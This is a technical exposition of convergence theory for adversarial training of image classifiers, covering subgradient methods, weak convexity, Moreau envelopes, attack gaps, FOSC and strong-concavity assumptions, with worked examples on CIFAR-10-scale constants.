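Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, over 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The main comparison stayed within the setting their theory covers, with smooth activations and no batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the current batch. They report that robust accuracy rose faster with DDi early in training and that training was more stable. However, the comparison is by epoch, and an epoch of DDi takes more computation than an epoch of PGD training, so robust accuracy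 may not rise faster per hour.

An ablation in the paper puts ReLU units, batch normalization and momentum back in. The paper acknowledges its main limitation here, which is that PGD training of networks with ReLU and batch normalization still performs better and current theory cannot explain why. Most people train such networks, but both components break the theory's assumptions. ReLU makes the gradient discontinuous, and batch normalization makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in its batch, so the inner maximum no longer splits into one search per image. Cevher, a co-author of the paper, remarks in the course slides that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

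*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applies the idea to language models. One variant it describes selects, for each sample in a batch, the adversarial example whose gradient gives the best update. Selection alone would not help in the two-gradient example, where a step using either gradient raises the robust loss and only a step using a mixture of the two lowers it.

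### Convergence without descent

*Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023) presents DDi as the "first theoretically correct descent method for Adversarial Training". That may well be right, but a method can converge even if some of its steps raise the robust loss.

Subgradient methods are the standard case. Suppose that φ is convex, so that the gradient v at whichever maximizer the attack returns is a subgradient. Let θ* be a minimizer and take the step θ_new = θ − ηv. Expanding the square gives:

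‖θ_new − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨v, θ − θ*⟩ + η²‖v‖²

Since v is a subgradient, ⟨v, θ − θ*⟩ ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ*), so:

‖θ_new − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ*)) + η²‖v‖²

The middle term is proportional to η and the last term to η². Any step size below 2(φ(θ) − φ(θ*))/‖v‖² therefore moves the parameters closer to the minimizer, even if the step doesn't lower the loss.

The two-input example shows both things happening at once. Add a third allowed input whose loss is 0.5 for all parameters, so that φ has a minimum value, 0.5. The nearest minimizer to the starting point is (−0.5, −1.5). Training with η = 0.1, and with an attack that returns a at the initial tie, then goes as follows:

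| Updates made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst input | tie | b | a | a | b | a | a | b | a | a | tie |
| Robust loss | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Distance to the minimizer | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.26 |

The robust loss jumps to 1.2 and takes ten updates to fall below its starting value, but the distance shrinks at every update. Over the ten updates, the attack returns a seven times and b three times, matching the weights 0.7 and 0.3 in the shortest vector. The parameters end at (−0.1, −0.3), where ten steps of the same η against (0.1, 0.3) would have taken them. Ordinary training, with one attack per update, produces the mixture by alternating between a and b.

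To get a rate, add up the inequality over T steps. If the starting distance is D and no subgradient is longer than G, then:

lowest φ(θ) along the way − φ(θ*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The first term shrinks with more steps, but only a smaller η reduces the second. Setting η = D/(G√T) reduces the whole bound to DG/√T. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses subgradients in this way for several agents that train together on a convex loss.

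When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the attack loss dropped sharply each time they reduced the step size, which looks like the effect of a floor set by the step size. Kinks in the robust loss are only one possible cause, since the noise from small random batches produces the same pattern in ordinary training. Because of that noise, ordinary training also often takes steps that raise the loss on the full training set, and practitioners don't regard this as a fault.

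For a deep network, φ is not convex, so the inequality for ⟨v, θ − θ*⟩ can fail. The argument then requires a different measure of progress, which the next section introduces.

### How often inputs tie

The robust loss is differentiable at almost every θ, so exact ties with different gradients occur only on a set of measure zero. But near-ties can also cause a step to raise the robust loss if the step is long enough. Lowering the loss at b in the example by 0.01 makes a the only maximizer at θ = (0, 0). The corollary is then true there, but only for steps shorter than 0.005, and a step of 0.1 still raises the robust loss from 1 to 1.19. A repair that counted only exact ties would use a alone and take the same step as ordinary training, so any practical version has to treat nearly equal losses as equal.

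Near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, but the final inputs were about as far apart as random points in the box, with angles between them close to 90°. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* shows the same pattern under the heading "Optimized perturbations are typically not unique!" Attacks from different starting points end well apart, at similar losses far above the loss on the clean image.

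However, both measurements concern only the inputs. Two distant inputs may still give nearly the same gradient in θ, and a tie between them would then be harmless.

Averaging over many images also weakens the effect. Let hᵢ be the gradient at the input that the attack returned for image i, and let h be the average of these over n images. Applying Danskin's formula to each image gives the slope of the robust loss along −h:

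φ′(θ; −h) = −‖h‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ max { ⟨h, hᵢ − u⟩ : u a tied gradient of image i }

An image without a tie adds nothing to the sum. If only one image in 100 has a tie, the robust loss can rise only if two of that image's tied gradients differ by more than 100 times the length of h. For the loss to rise, either many images must have ties with conflicting gradients, or h must be small because the gradients of different images nearly cancel.

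If h shrinks as training proceeds, ties should matter most near the end, but Latorre and colleagues measured their gain near the beginning. Some of that gain may therefore come from something else, such as using several attacked inputs per image instead of one. Running PGD training with the same number of attacks per image and averaging their gradients would help separate the two explanations.

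## Convergence when the attack comes within a known gap of the maximum

The subgradient argument in the previous section needs φ to be convex, which it is not for a deep network. A weaker version of the argument still works if the loss is smooth in the parameters, however irregular it is in the input. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves a convergence theorem of this kind for any attack whose loss always comes within a fixed gap e of the true maximum, regardless of how the attack finds its input.

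### Weak convexity

As before, g(θ, x′) is the loss at the allowed input x′. The main assumption is that g has a Lipschitz gradient in θ, with one constant β that serves for every x′ in B. (Jin and colleagues write ℓ for β and ε for e.) The loss then curves downward no faster than a parabola:

g(θ′, x′) ≥ g(θ, x′) + ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x′), θ′ − θ⟩ − (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Adding (β/2)‖θ‖² cancels the downward curvature in θ, so g(θ, x′) + (β/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for each x′. The added term does not depend on x′, so the maximum of this sum over x′ is φ(θ) + (β/2)‖θ‖². A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is weakly convex with constant β. This argument does not depend on the shape of the loss in x′, so the theorem does not require concavity in x′. The average over n training points is weakly convex with the same constant.

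*Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2018) illustrates the idea with |θ² − 1|, the larger of θ² − 1 and 1 − θ², for which β = 2. The function has a rounded peak at 0 and a kink at each of its minima, −1 and 1. Adding θ² turns it into the larger of 2θ² − 1 and 1, which is convex because it is flat between −1 and 1 and curves upward outside that interval. Weak convexity allows kinks where the slope jumps up, as at the bottom of a V, but not kinks where it jumps down, because adding a parabola cannot remove a jump in slope.

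### The gradient at an imperfect input

Suppose the attack returns an input x̂ with g(θ, x̂) ≥ φ(θ) − e, and let h = ∇_θ g(θ, x̂) be the gradient that the training program uses. For any other parameters θ′, the worst-case loss is at least the loss at x̂, so:

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, x̂) ≥ g(θ, x̂) + ⟨h, θ′ − θ⟩ − (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Replacing g(θ, x̂) by its lower bound gives the inequality on which the whole theorem rests:

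φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) − e + ⟨h, θ′ − θ⟩ − (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

With e = 0 and β = 0, this is the subgradient inequality for convex functions. The only effect of an imperfect attack is to lower the right-hand side by e.

A small gap in loss is enough, even though the update uses a gradient, because smoothness relates the loss gap to the gradient error. Suppose temporarily that φ also has a Lipschitz gradient with constant β. The difference φ − g(·, x̂) is never negative, is at most e at θ, and has a Lipschitz gradient with constant 2β. By the descent inequality, one gradient step of size 1/(2β) would lower this difference by at least ‖∇φ(θ) − h‖²/(4β). Since the difference cannot fall below zero, ‖∇φ(θ) − h‖² ≤ 4βe. The quantity 4βe also appears in the final bound.

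### The Moreau envelope

A proof also needs a quantity that shrinks as training approaches a stationary point. The gradient of φ does not shrink near a kink, as the one-weight model showed. For |θ² − 1|, the slope at θ = 1.01 is 2.02, although a minimum lies only 0.01 away. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) note in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* that, as a result, a stopping rule with a small enough target accuracy may accept only an exactly stationary point.

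The Moreau envelope is a smoothed copy of φ. For a parameter λ > 0, it is:

φ_λ(θ) = min over θ′ of φ(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2λ)

The minimization looks for parameters with a low robust loss but charges for the distance from θ. Take λ = 1/(2β), write φ̃ for the resulting envelope, and let p be the minimizing θ′. The charge is then β‖θ′ − θ‖², twice what is needed to make φ convex, so p is unique. The envelope has a continuous gradient, even where φ has a kink:

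∇φ̃(θ) = 2β(θ − p)

Davis and Drusvyatskiy note that the point p lies at distance ‖∇φ̃(θ)‖/(2β) from θ, that its robust loss is no higher than that of θ, and that φ has a subgradient at p with norm at most ‖∇φ̃(θ)‖. A small envelope gradient therefore means that θ is close to a nearly stationary point, even if θ itself is next to a kink and φ is steep there.

In the example |θ² − 1|, every θ between 0.5 and 1.5 has p = 1, so the envelope there is 2(θ − 1)². At θ = 1.01 the envelope's gradient is 0.04, while the slope of φ is 2.02. The training program never computes the envelope or p. The proof uses them only to measure progress.

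### Deriving the bound

Let G be an upper bound on the length of every gradient ∇_θ g(θ, x′). Training makes T updates θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηh_t with a fixed step size η, starting at θ₀, and p_t is the minimizing point for θ_t. The envelope at θ_{t+1} is a minimum over all θ′, so the particular choice θ′ = p_t gives an upper bound:

φ̃(θ_{t+1}) ≤ φ(p_t) + β‖p_t − θ_t + ηh_t‖²

Expanding the square, and using φ̃(θ_t) = φ(p_t) + β‖p_t − θ_t‖², gives:

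φ̃(θ_{t+1}) ≤ φ̃(θ_t) + 2ηβ⟨h_t, p_t − θ_t⟩ + η²βG²

The inequality for an imperfect attack, with θ′ = p_t, controls the dot product:

⟨h_t, p_t − θ_t⟩ ≤ φ(p_t) − φ(θ_t) + e + (β/2)‖p_t − θ_t‖²

Next, φ(θ′) + β‖θ′ − θ_t‖² remains convex after subtracting (β/2)‖θ′‖². Its value at θ_t therefore exceeds its minimum, at p_t, by at least (β/2)‖p_t − θ_t‖². Rearranged, this reads:

φ(p_t) − φ(θ_t) ≤ −(3β/2)‖p_t − θ_t‖²

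The dot product is thus at most e − β‖p_t − θ_t‖², which equals e − ‖∇φ̃(θ_t)‖²/(4β). Substituting this gives the change in one update:

φ̃(θ_{t+1}) ≤ φ̃(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇φ̃(θ_t)‖² + 2ηβe + η²βG²

An update may raise φ, as the previous section showed, but it lowers the envelope whenever ‖∇φ̃(θ_t)‖² exceeds 4βe + 2ηβG². Now add up all T updates. The envelope never falls below the minimum of φ, so its total decrease is at most Δ = φ̃(θ₀) − min φ. Dividing by ηT/2 gives the theorem:

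mean of ‖∇φ̃(θ_t)‖² over the T updates ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2ηβG² + 4βe

Jin and colleagues set η = γ/√(T + 1) for a constant γ and obtain the same three terms, but count one more update. They adapted their proof from Davis and Drusvyatskiy's 2018 preprint on the convergence rate of the subgradient method. That proof assumes the subgradients are exact apart from random noise. When e = 0, the two bounds match.

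The same argument works with random batches. The inequality for an imperfect attack then applies to the average gradient over all possible batches, G² bounds the mean squared length of the batch gradient, and the left-hand side becomes an expected value.

### Assumptions about the step size and the gap

The first term falls as η grows, and the second rises. The best fixed choice is η = √(Δ/(βG²T)), which makes their sum 4G√(βΔ/T). The typical length of the envelope gradient therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), and reaching accuracy ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴. For a smooth objective with exact gradients, the number was proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε now takes 16 times as many updates instead of 4.

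The bound applies to an average over all parameter settings visited, so Jin and colleagues return one of them at random. At most a quarter of these settings can have an envelope gradient more than twice the root mean square, but the last setting, which practitioners often keep, could be one of them.

The constants β and G are harder to justify for a deep network. Even for a model with two weights that outputs θ₁θ₂x, the squared loss is a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights, and its gradient and curvature grow without limit as the weights grow. No finite β or G exists unless the weights stay bounded. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's version allows the parameters to be projected back onto a closed convex set, such as a ball, after each update. The attack gap enters that proof in the same way, but the result then applies to stationary points of the problem restricted to the ball.

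The attack gap e is the global maximum of the loss over the allowed set minus the loss the attack reaches, so an attack that stops at a lower local maximum can have a large gap. In the one-weight model at θ = 1.5, the gap at x′ = 0.5 is 1.5. Running the attack isn't enough to measure e, which also requires an upper bound on the true maximum. A later section covers whether PGD attains a small gap.

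The proof still works if the gap varies across training points and updates, and only the average gap affects the bound. A few images on which the attack falls far short of the maximum therefore do limited harm. If the gap shrinks like 1/√t during training, its average shrinks like 1/√T, and the third term goes to zero at the same rate as the others. Training could in principle start with an attack that uses little compute and strengthen it over time.

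With a constant gap e, the bound never falls below 4βe, however long training runs. A sharper proof could lower the factor 4, but it could not replace this floor with one that shrinks faster than e. Liang and colleagues' example, with loss max(θx′, 0)² and x′ between −1 and 1, illustrates why. Here φ(θ) = θ² and β = 2. An attack that always returns x′ = 0 has gap e = θ² and gives a zero gradient, so θ never changes. The squared envelope gradient stays at 16θ²/9, or about 1.8e, compared with the bound's floor of 8e.

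### A numerical case

Let β = 10, G = 2 and Δ = 2, which is roughly the starting loss of a ten-class classifier that gives every class equal probability. The table gives the bound on the root mean square of the envelope gradient for the best step size.

| Updates T | Step size η | e = 0 | e = 0.0001 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 0.00071 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
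| 1,000,000 | 0.00022 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000022 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

For comparison, 200 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128 take about 78,000 updates. With e = 0.01, the floor is 4 · 10 · 0.01 = 0.4, whose square root is 0.63. The optimization terms equal the floor at T = 8,000, and most of the updates after that barely lower the bound. To bring the root mean square down to 0.1, the attack's gap would have to be at most 0.00025, even with unlimited training.

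The theorem is uninformative when the gap is large. The envelope gradient is a subgradient of φ at p, so its squared length never exceeds G². The floor reaches G² when e = G²/(4β), which is 0.1 here, and from that gap upward the theorem's bound is no tighter than G². For cross-entropy, an attack has about this gap if it leaves the correct label with 55% probability when the worst input leaves it with 50%.

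The required step sizes are also small. With a fixed η = 0.1, the term 2ηβG² is 8, twice the trivial bound of 4. These constants are only illustrative, but they show how little the theorem guarantees for a moderately imperfect attack.

### Getting a known gap, or doing without one

The theorem does not count the computation the attack requires, so it does not conflict with Bernasconi and colleagues' exponential lower bound, which counts every evaluation of the loss and its gradient.

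An attack can bound its gap without assuming concavity by covering the allowed set with sample inputs. If every allowed input lies within distance s of a sample, the best sample has a gap at most proportional to s. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) improve this to a bound proportional to s² in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*. They add to each sample's loss the increase that a short gradient step is certain to achieve. If K is larger than the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the resulting estimate of the maximum falls short of the true one by at most Ks². An attack that takes one projected gradient step of size 1/K from every sample and returns the best endpoint has the same guarantee, because the loss at each endpoint is at least the estimate for its starting sample.

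The number of samples is prohibitive for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and halving s multiplies the number of samples by roughly 2 to the power 3,072, a number with 925 digits. Luo and colleagues name adversarial training as an application, but their formulation adds one shared change to every input. Their experiments use a toy problem and robust logistic regression on two small datasets.

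In *EXOTIC*, Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee (2025) seek the global minimum of the robust loss rather than a stationary point, which may be far from it. They study losses that are convex in θ but need not be concave in the input, and prove that if θ has d coordinates, some choice of d + 1 allowed inputs gives the same minimum value as the whole allowed set. In the one-weight model, d + 1 = 2, and the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 give the correct minimum of 0.25. Their algorithm searches over such choices with a tree and fits θ to each one with a convex solver that stops early. The analysis accounts for the solver's error, which is deterministic and always in the same direction, unlike mean-zero noise. However, this error comes from fitting θ, whereas e comes from the attack. The method also cannot scale to a deep network, whose loss is not convex in θ and whose d may be in the millions.

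Fiez and colleagues avoid the gap by changing the objective. They treat the attack as a fixed algorithm and minimize the attack loss, differentiating through the steps that produced x̂. In the one-weight model at θ = 2, this means using the slope 5.04 instead of 3.36. If the attack's output is a smooth function of θ, the attack loss is smooth too, and taking the best of several such attacks gives a weakly convex objective. They prove a rate of 1/ε⁴ with no floor. The result concerns a stationary point of the attack loss, so it does not guarantee robustness to inputs that the attack misses. The theorem also does not cover the usual form of PGD, whose output jumps as θ changes because of the sign function.

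### Why the theorem fails for ReLU networks

All the convergence rates above for non-convex losses require a smooth loss, which ReLU networks don't have. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example (1 − max(θ, 0))², the squared loss of a single ReLU unit with weight θ, input 1 and target 1. The loss is 1 for every negative θ and (1 − θ)² for positive θ, so its slope jumps from 0 to −2 at θ = 0. Adding a multiple of θ² can't make such a function convex, so no constant β exists.

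Taking the worst case over inputs does not remove the problem. If the input can range from 0.5 to 1.5, the robust loss for small positive θ is (1 − 0.5θ)², and the slope still drops from 0 to −1 at θ = 0. Larger networks have the same problem. *Convergence of a Stochastic Subgradient Method with Averaging* (2019) notes that the squared training loss of a ReLU network is not Clarke regular.

The theorem holds again on any bounded set of parameters if the activations are smooth. Its β then depends on how sharply the activation bends. A closer smooth approximation to ReLU gives a larger β, and the floor 4βe rises in proportion.

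### Asymptotic results for piecewise-smooth losses

For ReLU networks themselves, Davis and colleagues prove a weaker result, which gives no convergence rate. They assume that the graph of the loss splits into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly, which holds for the definable losses in the Danskin section. Along a continuous path that always moves against a subgradient, such a loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the shortest subgradient. Discrete updates follow these paths more closely as the steps shrink. If the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1/t does, and the parameters stay bounded, then every limit point of the parameters is Clarke critical, meaning the Clarke subdifferential there contains zero.

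Clarke criticality is also a weaker conclusion than stationarity. In the single-unit example, θ = 0 is Clarke critical because the subdifferential there is the interval from −2 to 0, which contains zero. But increasing θ slightly from 0 lowers the loss at rate 2.

The robust loss of a definable network is definable, so this theorem covers φ if the training program uses true subgradients of φ. Even an exact attack doesn't guarantee a true subgradient at a kink. Pauwels proves convergence with the stricter gradient formula, in which the matching entry for the input is zero. If every attack finds a global maximizer, the step sizes tend to zero but have an infinite sum, and the parameters stay bounded, then the robust loss converges. At every limit point of the parameters, zero lies in the convex hull of the allowed gradients. This result also gives no rate, and it doesn't allow for an attack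 gap.

*Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions* (Bolte, Le and colleagues, 2024) studies errors that persist throughout training. Each update uses a vector within a fixed distance δ of a true subgradient. On the continuous path, the loss still falls wherever every subgradient is longer than δ. The paper proves that, with vanishing steps, the parameters end up within Cδ^ρ of the set of critical points, where C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the function. A similar result holds for constant steps in the limit of small step sizes. The error must be small, because for a function such as |θ|, whose slope is 1 or −1, an error with δ > 1 can reverse every step.

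This result is the closest counterpart to Jin and colleagues' floor, but it is hard to apply to adversarial training. It requires the set of nearly critical points to be bounded, and in the single-unit example the set is unbounded because every negative θ is critical. The power law also holds only for semialgebraic losses, which excludes cross-entropy because of its logarithms and exponentials. Bolte and colleagues expect a similar result for cross-entropy, but without the explicit exponent.

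The more basic obstacle is that δ measures error in the subgradient, while e measures error in the loss. For smooth losses, the bound 4βe converts the loss error into a gradient error. This conversion can fail at a kink, as the example −|θ − x′| in the section on Danskin's theorem showed, so a small attack gap does not guarantee the small δ that Bolte and colleagues need.

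## Convergence when the loss is strongly concave in the input

We cannot determine an attack's gap e from its output alone, but if the loss is strongly concave in the input, one gradient at that output is enough to bound the gap. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proved a convergence theorem under this assumption in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*.

The loss g is μ-strongly concave in the input, with μ > 0, if every pair of allowed inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfies:

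g(θ, x₂) ≤ g(θ, x₁) + ⟨∇ₓ g(θ, x₁), x₂ − x₁⟩ − (μ/2)‖x₂ − x₁‖²

When the loss is strongly concave in the input, it lies below each of its tangent planes by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the point of tangency, so exactly one input in the allowed set maximizes the loss.

### The first-order stationary condition

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of an attacked input x̂ by its first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

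FOSC(x̂) = max { ⟨x′ − x̂, ∇ₓ g(θ, x̂)⟩ : x′ in B }

This is the largest further increase in loss that the tangent plane at x̂ predicts anywhere in the allowed set. It is never negative, since x′ = x̂ gives zero. It also doesn't require the true maximum, because the function being maximized is linear and its maximum over a box is at a corner. For a box of radius r around the training input x, this gives:

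FOSC(x̂) = r‖∇ₓ g(θ, x̂)‖₁ − ⟨x̂ − x, ∇ₓ g(θ, x̂)⟩

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. FOSC is zero when every coordinate of x̂ either has zero slope or is at the edge of the box toward which the loss rises. PGD computes the same gradient before each step, so monitoring FOSC during an attack adds almost no computation.

The quantity is borrowed from the Frank–Wolfe algorithm of 1956, where it is called the Frank–Wolfe gap. As *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (2016) notes, it is zero exactly at stationary points, even when the objective is not convex. When the objective is convex and the goal is to minimize it, the gap also bounds the distance from the optimal value, according to *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023). An attack maximizes, so it needs concavity for the same bound. The one-weight model, whose loss (θx′ − 1)² is convex in the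 input, shows what can happen otherwise:

| θ | Attack's input | FOSC | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.68 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the attack has stopped at the wrong local maximum, and FOSC does not detect this. FOSC is a lower bound on the attack gap when the loss is convex in the input, because the loss then lies above its tangent planes, and an upper bound when the loss is concave.

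### From a small FOSC to a small gradient error

Suppose that FOSC(x̂) ≤ c and that x* is the worst input. Apply the definition of strong concavity twice, once with the tangent plane at x̂ and once with the plane at x*, and add the two inequalities. The loss values cancel, which leaves:

μ‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ ⟨∇ₓ g(θ, x̂), x* − x̂⟩ + ⟨∇ₓ g(θ, x*), x̂ − x*⟩

The first term on the right is at most c, by the definition of FOSC. The second is at most zero, because no move within the box away from the maximum x* can raise the loss to first order. Therefore:

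‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ c/μ

To bound the error that this distance causes in the training update, Wang and colleagues assume that the parameter gradient changes between two inputs by at most L_θx times the distance between them. The gradient used in training then differs from the true gradient of the robust loss by at most L_θx√(c/μ). Their theorem requires FOSC ≤ c at every training point, but the bound on the average error depends only on the batch's average FOSC.

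Strong concavity also removes the kinks. If a change in θ changes the input gradient by at most L_xθ per unit of distance, a similar argument shows that the worst input moves by at most L_xθ/μ per unit. With L_θθ as the Lipschitz constant of the parameter gradient in θ, φ has a Lipschitz gradient with constant:

L = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/μ

In Cevher's example, the loss is θx′ with x′ between −1 and 1, and the robust loss |θ| has a kink at 0. Subtracting x′² from the loss makes it strongly concave in x′ with μ = 2. For θ between −2 and 2, the worst input is then x* = θ/2 and the robust loss is θ²/4, which is smooth. Its second derivative is 1/2, which equals the value of L from the formula, since L_θθ = 0 and L_θx = L_xθ = 1. If an attack at θ = 1 returns 0.3 instead of 0.5, its FOSC is 0.28 and the bound on its squared distance from x* is 0.14, compared with a true value of 0.04.

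### The theorem

Let Δ = φ(θ₀) − min φ, and let σ² bound the variance of the batch gradient computed at the exact worst inputs. Because φ is smooth, the proof can use the ordinary descent inequality and doesn't need the Moreau envelope. For η ≤ 1/L, one update changes the robust loss as follows, on average over the choice of batch:

average of φ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ φ(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇φ(θ_t)‖² + ηL²_θx c/μ + Lη²σ²

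Adding up T updates and choosing η = √(Δ/(TLσ²)) gives Theorem 1:

mean of the expected ‖∇φ(θ_t)‖² over T updates ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L²_θx c/μ

The theorem requires T ≥ ΔL/σ², which ensures that η ≤ 1/L. This is the corrected version of the result. Wang and colleagues credit Jiaojiao Fan with finding a bug in the original proof.

This result bounds the gradient of φ itself, whereas the theorem without concavity bounds only the gradient of the envelope. The first term of the bound comes from batch noise. If every batch contains the whole training set and η = 1/L, that term becomes 2LΔ/T, so the number of updates needed for accuracy ε grows like 1/ε², as it does for any smooth objective.

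For a numerical case, take σ = 1, Δ = 2, L_θθ = 10, L_θx = L_xθ = 5 and μ = 0.5, so that L = 10 + 25/0.5 = 60. If the attack guarantees c = 0.01, the second term is:

2 · 25 · 0.01/0.5 = 1.0

This is the floor that remains however many updates are run. The first term falls to 0.1 after 192,000 updates, about 2.5 times the number in 200 passes over CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128. The required step size is about 0.0004, while Wang and colleagues started training at 0.01. Lowering the floor to 0.1 as well would require an attack with c = 0.001.

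Strong concavity guarantees e ≤ c, so the theorem that doesn't assume concavity also applies here, and it gives a lower floor on the squared envelope gradient, 4 · 10 · 0.01 = 0.4. The main advantage of the new theorem is that c can be measured.

### Why the assumption fails for ReLU networks

The regions on which a ReLU network's class scores are linear, already used in the section on Danskin's theorem, also settle the question of concavity. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the exact matrix of second derivatives of cross-entropy inside such a region:

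H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

The columns of W are the input gradients of the class scores, and p is the vector of class probabilities. For any direction u, the curvature uᵀHu is the variance of the scores' slopes along u, with classes drawn according to p. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the region. Strong concavity would require uᵀHu ≤ −μ‖u‖² for every u, which no choice of weights can achieve.

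Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, had already proved that H has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere, and that its rank is at most about the number of classes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the loss within a region therefore has no curvature in more than 3,000 of the 3,072 input dimensions. The slope can drop abruptly at the boundaries between regions, so the loss may look concave over longer distances. But strong concavity must hold for all pairs of allowed inputs, and it fails for pairs inside the same region.

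Networks with smooth activations have an additional curvature term that can be negative, so the assumption isn't impossible for them. It is still hard to reconcile with successful training. By strong concavity, the loss at x* exceeds the loss at any other allowed input x′ by at least (μ/2)‖x′ − x*‖². Some corner of the box differs from x* by at least r in each of the d coordinates, and cross-entropy is never negative at that corner. So at every training point:

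robust loss ≥ μr²d/2

For CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 and μ = 0.5, this is 0.76, so under the assumption the network could never give the right label more than 47% probability at the worst input. A robust loss of 0.01 would require μ to be at most about 0.0066. With the other constants unchanged, that would weaken the theorem by raising its floor from 1.0 to about 76.

The inner problem becomes easier to solve as the radius shrinks because a smooth loss is nearly linear on a small box. Wang and colleagues write that the problem becomes "more concave and easier to solve", but being nearly linear does not make the loss strongly concave.

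*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) states that the inner problem "is not strongly concave in practice" and doesn't assume strong concavity in its analysis. Two worst inputs in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so the gradient of the robust loss can jump by at most 2L_θx r at a kink. Unlike the bound L_θx√(c/μ), this bound doesn't shrink when the attack improves.

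### Penalizing large perturbations

Wang and colleagues justify strong concavity by pointing to distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst data distribution near the observed one. They cite Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, who do obtain strong concavity, but for a different objective. They replace the hard limit on the size of the change by a penalty. With the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the loss at a training input x becomes:

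φ_γ(θ) = max over all x′ of g(θ, x′) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

If the input gradient of g has Lipschitz constant L_xx, the loss curves upward no faster than a parabola with second derivative L_xx. Subtracting the penalty lowers this bound by γ, so for γ > L_xx the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave with μ = γ − L_xx, and gradient ascent converges linearly to the unique maximum. The x′² subtracted in the example above was a penalty of this kind, with γ = 2.

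Their Theorem 2, on which Wang and colleagues modelled their proof, bounds the mean squared gradient of the average penalized loss by:

σ√(8LΔ/T) + 2L²_θx e/(γ − L_xx)

Here e is the attack gap for the penalized loss, and Δ and σ² are defined for the same loss. The constant L is the smoothness constant above with μ = γ − L_xx.

The penalty also limits how far the attack can move the input. Its slope is zero at the clean input x, so the worst input lies within ‖∇ₓ g(θ, x)‖/(γ − L_xx) of x. A larger γ reduces both this bound and the theorem's floor by the same factor. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness.

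The penalized loss also bounds the loss under a hard limit on the perturbation, because every input within Euclidean distance s of x has a loss of at most φ_γ + γs²/2. In the example at θ = 1, the penalized loss is 0.25, so the bound for x′ between −1 and 1 is 1.25, while the true robust loss is 1. The extra term γs²/2 can be large for images. With r = 8/255, the corners of the CIFAR-10 box lie at a squared distance of 3.02 from the centre, which adds 1.51γ to the bound.

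The method also needs smooth activations. At the corner of a ReLU unit, the slope of the loss can jump up, so no finite L_xx exists and no quadratic penalty makes the loss concave there. Singla and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the second-order approximation of a ReLU network's loss strongly concave, but the approximation omits these jumps. Sinha and colleagues prove that the penalized maximum is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks, and they recommend ELU units, which replace the corner with an exponential curve. Training with their method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial methods.

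On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found that the penalized loss for a trained ELU network was concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved γ to train against larger changes, concavity failed for more than 10%. Their method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones, especially under the max-norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. For large changes, they describe their method as a heuristic like the others.

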